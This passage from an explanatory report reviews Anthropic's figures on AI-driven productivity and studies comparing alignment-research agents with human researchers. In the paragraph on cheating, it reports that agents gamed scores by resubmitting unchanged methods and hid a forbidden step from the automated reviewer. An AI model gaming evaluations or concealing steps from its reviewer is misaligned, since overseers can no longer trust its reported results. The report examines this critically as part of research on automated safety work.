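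| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Staff's estimate of their output with AI | – | 4 times as much in March 2026 | median of 130 people's guesses |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | a Claude model judged success |
| Speedup of a small training program | about 3 times in May 2025 | about 52 times in April 2026 | it depends on how slow the original program was |

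Anthropic collected all these figures itself, on its own staff and models. The company has an interest in showing that its products work, although it also uses the figures to argue for having the option to slow AI development. It thinks the staff's estimate is somewhat too high and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains.

A large increase in code or other output doesn't mean AI is improving at the same rate. By Amdahl's law, quadrupling output would double Anthropic's overall progress only if the speedup applied to two thirds of everything that progress depends on, including waiting for training runs to finish. This may help explain why the company has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

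The figures also don't separate safety work from capabilities work, and much of the code presumably serves both. The training-program test is the closest to pure capabilities research. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup on that test.

AI models' judgement seems to be improving more slowly than their execution. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People can therefore still contribute, at least when their judgement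 is good, which is some support for tools that keep them involved.

### Agents set beside 28 researchers

In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help to develop new models. In an early test, the company's agents worked on the known safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, but they had a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

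*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a broader comparison. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw its score and tried again.

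For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a benchmark would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

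For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

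The conditions were uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The scoring was also harsh for a single attempt. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

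Luck of that size wouldn't explain a 65-point lead on deception, and other checks support the agents' methods. The leading method for each problem also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 (about $4 an hour each), not counting the processors they used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher for eight hours.

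The experiment also tested whether human direction helps. In 30 further runs, the agents started from one researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The human ideas did not improve the results. This is evidence against the view that agents need an expert to direct them, at least on problems with a clear score. It provides little evidence about close coupling, because the agents received each idea only once, at the start, and could drop it, and nobody was monitoring the runs to notice six hours in that a promising method was going wrong.

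The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues removed these runs, but other cheating may have gone undetected. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so these results are also largely self-reported. The researchers have published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work.

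The results offer some support for the hope that AI can speed up safety research, but less for the hope that it will speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, because on harder problems a person may not recognise an agent's mistakes. Kees and janus associated capabilities research with quick experiments that have a clear score. The wordy, philosophical work that they hoped to speed up has no such score, and the agents didn't attempt it.

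Apart from the benchmarks and the list of rules, little in the agents' procedure is specific to safety. Someone who replaced the deception tests with programming tests could probably use much of the same published code to make a model more capable.
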